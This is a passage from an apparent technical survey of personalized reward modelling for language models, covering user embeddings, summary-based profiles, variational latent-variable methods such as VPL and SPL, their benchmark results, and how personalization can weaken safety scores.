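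A developer can check how the router uses its experts by calculating the entropy of the weights for each prompt and the entropy of the weights averaged over all prompts. If both are near 1, the router gives all experts similar weight. If both are near 0, it uses only one expert. Useful specialists need low entropy for single prompts and high entropy for the average.

### Minorities and the number of groups

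In the simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, a single reward function predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times larger. Learning several reward functions corrects this loss of accuracy only if the smaller group gets its own reward function.

Suppose there are three groups of users and the developer allows two reward functions. Half of the comparisons are between a detailed answer and a brief one, and half are between a serious answer and a joking one.

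| Group | Share of users | Picks detailed | Picks serious | Prediction for detailed | Prediction for serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 83% |

The best fit groups A and C together, because separating A from B reduces error far more than separating C does. The merged group's predicted chance of picking the serious answer is (55 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/60, or 83%. A single reward for everyone would have predicted 86%, so people in C gain almost nothing on jokes.

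More comparisons from those users will not help. Expectation–maximization will assign them to A with higher probability, because they share A's preference about detail and neither of B's preferences. Blending the two functions, as PAL would, doesn't help either, because both give serious answers higher scores, and so does every blend of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't generalize to a user outside the region its prototypes span.

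A third reward function would solve the problem by raising accuracy for group C from 50% to 90%. But average accuracy would rise only from 88% to 90%, so, as with a rare reward dimension, the average gives little reason to add one. The number of groups should therefore be chosen based on accuracy for the worst-predicted users as well as average accuracy.

Using too many reward functions causes milder problems than using too few. Shen and colleagues found that surplus experts mostly received low weights, but the router needed more labeled examples to choose among the experts. They suggest merging experts whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, specialization fell steadily as the number of experts grew from 10 to 50.

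The result of expectation–maximization also depends on where it starts, so a small group can appear in one run but not in another. Small groups provide little data for fitting a reward function. With 200 users, group C would have ten members, and at 15 comparisons each, they would make 150 choices in total.

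## Conditioning one model on a user embedding or profile

A mixture can only blend the reward functions it already has, which is why group C fared so badly. The alternative is to train a single reward model that takes information about the user as input, along with the prompt and the response. All users then share the same weights, and only the user information personalizes the reward. Its effect can also depend on the prompt. A fixed weight on brevity favors short answers to everything, whereas a model conditioned on the user can learn that someone wants short recipes and long explanations of tax law. However, the model may learn to ignore the user information.

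### User identifiers

The simplest input is a label that identifies the user. Dong and colleagues tested a reward model with a label such as "User 4" placed before the prompt. They trained it in the usual way on comparisons from all users.

On P-SOUPS, where users have opposite preferences, the model didn't learn individual preferences, and more data didn't help. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the strong disagreement between users. Such disagreement could stall learning at the start of training. Suppose user 1 picks the concise answer from a pair and user 2 picks the detailed one. A model that ignores identifiers gives both answers the same score, so the two comparisons push the reward gap in opposite directions with equal strength (0.5) and cancel out. To make progress, the model has to learn that changing the identifier from "1" to "2" reverses the value of length, but the characters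 themselves contain no information about that.

Identifiers are also useless for people who join after training, because the model has never seen "User 7" choose anything.

### Learned embeddings

Li and colleagues replace the label with trainable numbers. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector before processing it. Their method puts a few extra vectors in front of the prompt's vectors, and the model processes them like additional tokens. Each user's embedding is e₀ + oᵤ, the common vector plus a personal offset. At two bytes per number, ten vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 82 KB per user, about a hundredth of the size of the rank-8 private adapter in the earlier example.

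For a reward model, the loss on each comparison is

α log(1 + exp(−gapᵤ)) + (1 − α) log(1 + exp(−gap₀))

Here gapᵤ is the reward gap in favor of the chosen response when the model receives the user's embedding, and gap₀ is the gap when it receives e₀ alone. The first term fits the individual, while the second trains an ordinary pooled reward on the same data.

Without the second term, training would use only the sum e₀ + oᵤ. Adding a vector to e₀ and subtracting it from every offset would leave all predictions unchanged, so the loss would not determine e₀, which is what new users get. When Li and colleagues set α to 1, accuracy for known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy with e₀ alone fluctuated wildly during training.

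In their main test, they replaced the choices of ten Reddit TL;DR annotators with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. Like Chidambaram and colleagues, they trained policies directly on the choices and derived the rewards from those policies.

| Version | Seven who prefer longer | Three who prefer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Ten vectors per user | 89.3% | 94.4% |
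| One vector per user | 85.9% | 94.2% |
| Ten vectors, without the common part | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Blend of five shared embeddings | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Blend of two shared embeddings | 82.3% | 51.2% |

A single vector is enough to recover the minority's preferences. In the last two rows, each user has only a list of weights on embeddings that all users share. Two shared embeddings should be enough to represent two preferences, so training probably failed to separate the groups.

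The policy wrote empty summaries for the three annotators who preferred short ones, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since someone who always picks the shorter text would like an empty one best. Real people who like brevity still want a summary, so a reward fitted to their choices can be badly wrong about responses unlike any they compared.

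The evidence from real users is weaker. On PRISM, Li and colleagues compared policies with and without embeddings, all of which also received the user's survey answers. With GPT-4o judging as the user, the policies with embeddings won or tied in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Because ties counted as wins for both sides, an even match would have scored above 50%. Half of the 20 users were new and had only the common vector, so individual embeddings can't explain any gain for them.

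A new user has no offset, so they get roughly the pooled reward, which is why this method did so badly for new users in the comparison with PAL. A developer could freeze the model and fit the new user's vectors, but a few dozen comparisons are too few to determine 40,960 numbers. The developer would only need to fit the weights if each user were represented as a blend of shared embeddings.

Another solution is to compute the user vector from text. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) encodes several written descriptions of a user and takes a weighted average of the encodings. An extra training term discourages the model from discarding any description by requiring that each encoding be recoverable from the average.

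### Reading a few past choices

A model can also read the user's past choices directly. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, add a small transformer, separate from the language model, and train it to predict preferences from examples:

1. Pick a training user or group, and split their data at random into examples and test items.
2. Turn each prompt and response into an embedding, and attach the known preference score to each example.
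3. Have the module read the examples and predict the missing scores of the test items.
4. Adjust the module to make the true scores more probable, and repeat with another user or group.

The number of examples varies during training, so the module learns to work with few or many. It receives no information about their order, so order can't affect the result. For a new user, the developer supplies that person's choices as examples, without further training.

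Zhao and colleagues tested this method on opinion surveys. With 15 or 20 examples, it matched the answers of unseen American demographic groups 7.1% better than the next-best method, and those of unseen countries 8.4% better. It also outperformed the other methods at predicting individuals' answers, using 12 of a person's answers on a topic to predict 18 others.

Results on comparisons between responses are mixed. The method adapted well to new PersonalLLM users with 30 comparisons, but Dong and colleagues found that it failed on P-SOUPS, as identifiers did. *P-GenRM* reports that, on real users' choices, the method scored 57.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.3% on PRISM, about 9 and 6 points below the pooled reward. Survey answers may be easier to predict because the questions share a topic, while these conversations cover many topics.

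Zhao and colleagues warn that the method can also fit harmful or biased preferences. The module is trained to predict choices similar to those in a user's examples, even when the examples favor harmful responses.

### PLUS: training the summarizer through the reward model

A user's past choices make a long input, much of it irrelevant to the next question. A short written profile avoids this if it keeps the relevant facts, but Nam and colleagues show that an ordinary summary can lose them. In their Pets dataset, half the simulated users prefer to hear about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summarizer wrote that one user liked "short, factual information", and for another it listed traits such as loyalty and playfulness, which fit both animals. The reward model receives only the summary, so it can't recover the missing preference.

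Their method, PLUS, trains the summarizer and the reward model together:

1. The summarizer reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a summary of under 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset.
2. The reward model reads the summary and scores two responses from another of the user's comparisons.
3. The summary earns −log(1 + exp(−gap)), the reward model's usual penalty with the sign reversed, so summaries that lead to better predictions earn more.
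4. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earn more than expected more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original summarizer.
5. The reward model trains on the same comparisons with the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on simulated users. For the birds-and-rabbits test, training covered only cats and dogs.

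| What the reward model receives | Cats or dogs | Birds or rabbits | Helpfulness or honesty | Several of four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 44.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Poddar and colleagues' latent vector | 100% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past choices as text | 100% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Untrained summary | 96.2% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 99.8% | 93.7% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
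| The user's true preference in words | 100% | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The latent vector failed on new animals, whereas a summary can include their names. On helpfulness or honesty, PLUS did as well as a model given the true preference. Using a stronger model to write the summaries did not make up for a lack of training, as GPT-4o's summaries reached only 59.3% even when paired with a reward model six times larger.

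Results on real people are weaker. PLUS scored 62.9% on new conversations with known PRISM users, compared with 59.8% for the pooled reward. On 308 new users, PLUS scored 59.7% and the pooled reward 62.9%. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive.

The summaries can also help models that had no part in the training. With them, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting new PRISM users' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1's stayed at 74.4%. Some of GPT-4o's gain may not come from information specific to each user, because several of the published summaries mention detailed answers and a range of perspectives, which would help predict almost anyone's choices. Giving GPT-4o another user's summary would show how much of the gain depends on having the right person's.

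### P-GenRM: writing criteria for each request

*P-GenRM* (February 2026) writes a new profile for every request. It reads three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. Then it describes the user, derives weighted scoring criteria for the current request, and scores each response against them. Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model writes example evaluations, and *P-GenRM* learns to imitate a filtered selection of them.
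2. In reinforcement learning, an evaluation earns 1 point if it scores the user's chosen response higher, and up to 0.5 more if its criteria cover the user's stated preferences. The model doesn't see those preferences and has to infer them from past choices.
3. Training continues with a growing share of difficult pairs, and only the correct choice earns points.

To score a response, the system can write several evaluations for the user and average them. It can also evaluate the response for similar users, as if each of them had asked. To find these users, it sorts all users into 50 groups by the embeddings of their written profiles and picks the nearest members of the user's group. The final score is the average of the evaluations for the user plus the average of those for the similar users.

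| Evaluations | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled reward) | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| 1 for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 for the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 for the user, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Standard errors are about 1.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM. Borrowing from eight similar users improved results by 1 to 2 points over using 16 evaluations alone, about as much as writing 16 more evaluations for the user. Borrowing from 16 users gave worse results than borrowing from none, probably because the additional users were less similar.

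The last row is close to the earlier test that compares a user's own reward with someone else's. Evaluations based on eight similar people were 6 to 8 points less accurate than one based on the user's own choices. That suggests users have real individual preferences, even on PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues found none that their method could recover. The difference may be partly because *P-GenRM* used versions of the datasets that other researchers had filtered for comparisons likely to depend on the user. A similar user's profile may also have been written with a different kind of request in mind.

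Accuracy also depended on the number of past choices. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two choices, the conditioned model was less accurate than the pooled reward.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) tests whether reward models can work out what a particular person wants from an answer. It takes questions from a community question-and-answer site, where the askers had explained their needs in detail, and uses about five personal criteria for each. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet those criteria and another to avoid them, producing 2,830 pairs.

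Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. Chosen responses were also slightly better in general quality, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for rejected ones. That helps to explain why models without information about the user score well above chance. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the responses, did best among these models, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject. It scored almost perfectly when given the true criteria, so the difficulty lies in inferring them.

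Adding the user's history to the input made general reward models less accurate. These models had learned to score a response to a prompt, and a list of old questions is neither a prompt nor a response. When a separate model first turned the history into predicted criteria, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often became more accurate than they were without the history.

Training on profiles helped only some models. The benchmark paper compared five kinds of reward model on three subjects, after fine-tuning them on Chatbot Arena data with and without a written description of each user. Adding the description improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The best result on every subject came from the smaller model without the description.

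### Stereotypes and stale profiles

Given a profile that lists someone's age, religion and country, a model may fill in the rest from what it associates with such people. These facts also predict a person's choices poorly. In the *P-GenRM* tests, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 52.0% of PRISM choices with no information about the user, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with past choices. The gain from demographics doesn't show how often they mislead the model, because a stereotype can improve average accuracy and still be wrong about a particular person.

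Profiles can also go out of date. A beginner who asked for simple explanations of programming may find them tedious a year later, but a stored summary will keep favoring them. *P-GenRM* rewrites the profile for each request, which helps when preferences depend on the situation. With o3 as the judge, rewritten profiles gave 63.9% on PRISM and fixed ones 58.5%. But *P-GenRM* draws past choices at random from the user's history, so a choice from last year is as likely to be drawn as one from yesterday. Favoring recent choices would be a simple remedy, but it would leave fewer to draw from.

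### Profiles that users can read and correct

A user can read a summary that says they prefer simple explanations and change it, which they can't do with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and letting them edit or remove information. This would address some of the failures above, since the former beginner could delete the outdated line and someone the system had stereotyped could correct their summary.

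A developer can have both a readable profile and a vector for each user. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write user profiles with two rewards. One depends on how well the text predicts the user's next choice, and the other on how well the text's embedding matches that choice. If the user edits the profile, the developer can recompute the vector from the new text.

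A readable profile can still be inaccurate. PLUS rewards a summary for improving predictions, not for being true or complete. One of its PRISM summaries describes a preference for balance between detail and brevity, from which the user learns very little. Developers should check that editing a profile changes the reward scores in the way the new wording implies.

Editing a profile also lets users ask directly for unsafe responses, although the provider can screen a written profile more easily than a vector. A profile can threaten the safety floor even if the user never asks for unsafe responses. For one PRISM user, *P-GenRM* gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100 and safety a weight of 5, because the user's past choices had raised no safety concerns. If each criterion is scored out of 10, an answer that gets 0 for safety instead of 10 loses only 0.5 points overall, while a 2-point lead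 on helpfulness adds 0.6.

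## Inferring a latent variable for each user

An embedding or a written summary is a single best guess about a user, and it doesn't show how much evidence supports the guess. Suppose z measures how much a user likes detail, so that a detailed answer's reward exceeds a brief one's by z. A newcomer who has made no choices and a regular user who doesn't care about detail both get a best guess of 0, but the developer would learn much more by asking the newcomer another question.

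Using only the best guess for z also makes predictions too confident. Someone with z = 2 picks the detailed answer 88% of the time. If z is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 2, averaging over its possible values gives about 78%. Latent-variable models therefore infer a probability distribution over z for each user.

### Detecting disagreement without identifying users

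*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a simpler method, which predicts how widely a response's scores vary across the population. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that a pooled reward trained on enough random pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that averages each response's chance of beating the others.

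Borda count doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot can mention a grant for low-income students, but most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average benefit is +1.2, but the answer mentioning the grant wins only 20% of comparisons.

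Distributional preference learning gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ. The probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean is 1 higher, it wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. Training can therefore fit disagreement by widening the spreads. (Another version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of scores.)

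Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which criterion applied. A low r² can therefore be a sign that annotators used conflicting criteria, even when the data doesn't record which criterion they used.

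The spread can also make a reward safer. A pooled reward scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% point of their distributions reduced this to 20%, or 13% with the version that uses fixed scores. For example, a harmful answer with mean 2 and spread 2 has a bottom 1% point of −2.7, while a refusal with mean 1 and spread 0.5 has one of −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher. Ranking by the mean was worse than the pooled reward, at 31% to 32%, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1% point.

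However, every user gets the same distribution. Its spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so more data won't narrow it. A personalized reward needs a separate estimate for each user.

### Variational Preference Learning

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, the reward is r(x, y, z), and the Bradley–Terry rule applies once z is known. Since z is unknown, the probability of a user's choices C is an average over all its possible values:

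P(C) = ∫ P(C | z) p(z) dz

The prior p(z) is the distribution assumed before the user has made any choices, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. Computing this average is impractical when z has hundreds of dimensions. VPL instead trains an encoder that reads some of the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution q(z) over plausible values. For any q,

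log P(C) ≥ average over q of log P(C | z) − KL(q ‖ p)

Training maximizes the right-hand side. The first term measures how well the reward model, here called the decoder, predicts the user's choices from values of z drawn from q. This term increases when the encoder captures what is distinctive about the user.

The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. For a dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is 0 when q matches the prior and 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The encoder should therefore describe a user confidently only if doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Developers usually multiply this term by a weight.

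The two sides of the inequality differ by the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Improving the encoder to raise the right-hand side therefore brings q closer to that posterior.

With language models, the encoder turns each comparison into a vector and uses an attention layer to merge up to eight of these vectors into μ and σ. The decoder receives a sampled z and the embedding of a new response. The two have to interact, because if the reward were s(x, y) + f(z), f(z) would cancel when one response's reward was subtracted from another's. A later variant, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), adds a separate user-specific shift to each of the two options being compared. These shifts don't cancel, but they don't depend on what the responses contain.

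Poddar and colleagues simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. Each user always preferred the response that scored higher on one quality. With two types of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, VPL on a small model (GPT-2) predicted 74.8% of choices and a pooled reward predicted 49.8%. With four types, VPL predicted 61.5% and the pooled reward 53.5%. VPL still beat the pooled reward when the researchers flipped a quarter of the choices that the encoder read, and did about as well as the pooled reward when they flipped half, which removes all information about the user.

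Two details limit what these results show. In the two-type test, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the types disagreed, so a pooled reward could do no better than chance. They also set the weight on the penalty to zero for UltraFeedback, so σ could shrink towards zero and reduce the distribution to a single guess. The encoder learned to tell the types apart, but the test provides no evidence that its uncertainty was meaningful.

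### Choosing the next question

As with the user weights in PReF, a system can use its uncertainty about z to choose the next question. A question's information gain is how much the answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty. If a new user is equally likely to be type A, who likes detail, or type B, who likes brevity, a question that revealed the type for certain would gain 1 bit.

| Choice offered | Type A picks the first | Type B picks the first | Overall | Information gain |
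|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed or brief answer | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Two near-identical answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Accurate or slightly inaccurate answer | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.05 bits |

The user's pick is equally hard to predict for the top two choices, but only the choice between detailed and brief helps identify the user's type. Asking about the choice where the pick is hardest to predict can therefore waste questions.

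In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain halved the number needed for the same performance. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an AI assistant that asks simulated users what they want from an answer. Each user cared about only two to four criteria. The model first learns which preferences tend to occur together, so one answer also updates its predictions about criteria it never asks about. After five questions, the assistant's responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, and adapting the questions to each user saved about one question per conversation.

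*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested question selection on real answers from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. Its system, which builds on VPL, picks the question expected to be most informative about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to be less than a set fraction as informative as the first. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the accuracy gain that a respondent's full set of answers provides, while standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. PAL couldn't have chosen questions this way because it produces only a point estimate for each user. Opinions on religion or politics may be more closely related to each other than choices between chatbot answers are, so a reward model might not be able to skip as many questions.

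### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail by learning to do without z. This happens in stages:

1. At the start of training, z is little more than noise, whereas the decoder receives the whole prompt and response. It can predict many choices from the text alone, because people often agree.
2. The noise in z makes the predictions worse, so training reduces z's influence on the score.
3. When the score no longer depends on z, distinguishing between users doesn't improve the first term of the objective. Only the penalty still affects the encoder, and it moves μ to 0 and σ to 1 for everyone, where the penalty is zero.
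4. Now z really is pure noise, so the decoder gains nothing by starting to use it.

After posterior collapse, the model is a pooled reward with an unused encoder. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the fitted decoder's probabilities don't depend on z. In that case, Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged because every z gives the data the same probability. A better encoder won't help unless the decoder also starts to use z.

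Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in VPL. On UltraFeedback data with four types of user, VPL collapsed with both language models and all three penalty weights they tried. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for a pooled reward.

Weakening the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse. At the lowest weight, 3 × 10⁻⁷, a penalty of 2.3 in each of the 1,024 dimensions would add only 0.0007 to the training loss. Using z to raise accuracy from 57% to 62% could reduce that loss by roughly 0.02, far more than the penalty would add. Training evidently got stuck before the model learned to use z. In the two-type test, VPL collapsed at the lowest weight but not at the two higher ones. Another common remedy is to start with a small weight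 and increase it gradually, but *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) notes that in practice this alone is not enough.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units rather than by looking at accuracy, because 57% might be the best that anyone could do on a difficult dataset. They run the encoder on all the evaluation users and calculate the variance of the inferred mean across users for each dimension of z. A dimension is active if that variance exceeds 0.005. For example, if half the users have a mean of 0.5 and half have −0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the dimension is active. If the means are 0.01 and −0.01, the variance is 0.0001 and it is inactive. VPL had no active dimensions in any of the four-type runs.

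A developer can also replace each user's z with random noise from the prior. If the predictions hardly change, the decoder is ignoring z.

z can have active units without being useful. In one two-type run, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the pooled reward. The encoder may have been recording something unrelated to taste, such as the topics of the comparisons it was given. Giving the decoder another user's z, as in the earlier tests for individual preferences, would show whether a user's own z helps predict their choices.

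### Swap-guided learning

Kim and Kim's remedy starts from an experiment on a simple dataset about pets. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. When VPL was working, the swap reversed the sign of the inferred mean and left the variance about the same. This makes sense because the opposite choices are equally strong evidence for the opposite taste. When VPL had collapsed, the swap changed neither the mean nor the variance.

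Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), adds this pattern to the training objective as an extra loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the log variance, and cos is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first part is 1 if swapping leaves the mean unchanged and 0 if it reverses the mean. The second part, with a small weight η, penalizes changes in the variance.

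SPL also passes z through a flow, a series of invertible transformations that reshapes z's normal distribution into a more complex one that can have several peaks. The part of the encoder's output that reverses under a swap controls how far the flow shifts z, and the part that stays the same controls how much the flow stretches it. SPL also changes the decoder, where z rescales and shifts the response's embedding.

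| | 3B model, two types | 3B model, four types | 8B model, two types | 8B model, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 62.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 57.0% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four user types, SPL had 82% of its dimensions active on the 3B model and 96% on the 8B model. With two types, the gain was only about 1 point. Poddar and colleagues' much larger gain came from data that excluded pairs on which the types agreed. Kim and Kim's pooled reward scored 62%, which suggests that both types preferred the same answer in many of their pairs.

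Kim and Kim also tested the components separately, using four types and the 8B model:

| Components added to VPL | Accuracy | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Swap loss and flow | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and new decoder | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The swap loss alone didn't prevent collapse here, and removing it from the full method lowered the score by only 0.1 points, compared with 3 points on the 3B model. The flow also uses the swapped choices, so the idea of an opposite user still contributes without the loss. The new decoder helped most when users were careless. With a quarter of the preferences wrong, the full method on the 3B model scored 61.4% with that decoder and 58.1% without it.

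Swapping a user's choices could be unsafe if they include safety comparisons, because the opposite user then prefers every harmful response the real user rejected. The loss places this opposite user at −μ, and the prior is symmetric, so a user with reversed safety judgements is as likely under the prior as the real one. The decoder never trains on the swapped choices and may not reverse its safety rankings, but the objective doesn't prevent it from reversing them. Leaving safety comparisons out of the encoder's input would remove this risk.

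### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to weights on shared reward dimensions. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), derives each user's weights from an inferred distribution.

The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and multiplies these together, so comparisons with smaller standard deviations count for more. For example, if one comparison gives a mean of 1 with standard deviation 0.5 and another gives −1 with standard deviation 1, the result has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45. A weakness of this formula is that every comparison reduces the uncertainty, even when the comparisons disagree. The two in this example point in opposite directions, yet the combined estimate is more certain than either of them.

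Each reward dimension has its own normal distribution in the same space. The closer a dimension's distribution is to the user's, in both mean and spread, the more weight that dimension gets. The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe.

Training then makes a prediction less confident when the dimensions disagree about a pair. If μ and σ² are the weighted mean and variance of the dimensions' reward gaps, VRF replaces the usual gap with

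μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)

If two equally weighted dimensions both have a gap of +1, the predicted probability is the usual 73%. If the gaps are +4 and −2, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 9, and the probability falls to 62%. The division never changes the sign of the mean gap, so for given weights it affects the model's confidence but not which response it ranks higher.

The table shows accuracy for new users.

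| | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF had the best score on all three datasets, but on real people's choices it beat the pooled reward by only 1.4 to 2 points, and results varied by about 0.5 to 1 point between runs. When Lee and colleagues trained VRF with the ordinary loss instead of the less confident one, its overall accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled reward's.

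VRF's probabilities were also usually better calibrated. On PRISM, the average difference between the predicted probability and how often the prediction was right fell from 8.4 points with the pooled reward to 2.7 with VRF. On TL;DR, it fell from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training comparisons per user, but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150.

### Real people and simulated types

VPL has also done poorly on real people's choices in other tests. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Chatbot Arena and PRISM users selected because their conversations seemed likely to reveal personal preferences. The median user had 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. On PRISM, VPL scored 58.3% with a 3B model and 58.2% with an 8B one, compared with 61.7% and 64.3% for a pooled reward. On Chatbot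 Arena, it trailed by more than 12 points with both models. The pooled reward had the advantage of training on the full datasets, including conversations that the selection had removed. But VPL also scored below the pooled reward in Rezk and colleagues' experiments.

Collapse alone wouldn't explain those results, because a collapsed model should do about as well as a pooled reward. A more likely explanation is that z captures chance features of the few comparisons it is inferred from, or that the more complicated model is harder to train.

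Most of the successes involve simulated users who fall into two to four types. z needs only 2 bits to identify one of four types, and the simpler grouping methods described earlier could do the same job. In one robot task, however, Poddar and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with their own ranking of five places to put a bowl, and VPL clearly beat the pooled reward. But these tests include little of how real people can differ by degrees, change their minds and want different things on different topics.

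The UltraFeedback tests also treat honesty as a user preference. In the two-type version that Poddar and colleagues used, every pair contains a more helpful response and a more honest one, and half of the simulated users always prefer the more helpful one. A reward model can reach high accuracy for these users only by scoring the less honest response higher. If a developer's safety floor includes honesty, a better score on this test means more violations of the floor.

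## How fitting one user can weaken shared safety

A reward function fitted to a user who prefers less honest answers will favor those answers too. Personalization can also weaken safety when the user's choices are unrelated to safety, for example when the user only compares summaries or travel tips. The experiments below use systems with no built-in safety floor.

### The RewardBench experiment

Dong and colleagues measured the personalization tax by fine-tuning a reward model, already trained on safety and reasoning, on users' choices. They compared its scores before and after on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with agreed right answers.

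| Reward model | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 51–65% | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| P-SOUPS, one per user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| PersonalLLM, one per user | 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| TL;DR, one per user | 65% | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
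| TL;DR, pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |

The paper summarizes the loss as up to 20%. For the individual models, the 20-point drop was in chat on P-SOUPS, while safety fell by 10 points and reasoning by 7. That still more than doubled the safety errors, from 8 in 100 comparisons to 18. On PersonalLLM, safety fell by 4 points and reasoning by 1. On TL;DR, nothing got worse. (RewardBench's safety section includes harmless requests that only look dangerous, so some of the new errors may be excessive caution.)

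The pooled rewards did worse than the individual ones in every column, so fitting one user can't be the whole cause. Safety seems to fall because of further training on comparisons that don't cover it, and mixing users who disagree makes the drop larger. But a developer can also leave the original reward model unchanged, and that model scored 92% on safety.

### Why disagreement goes with larger losses

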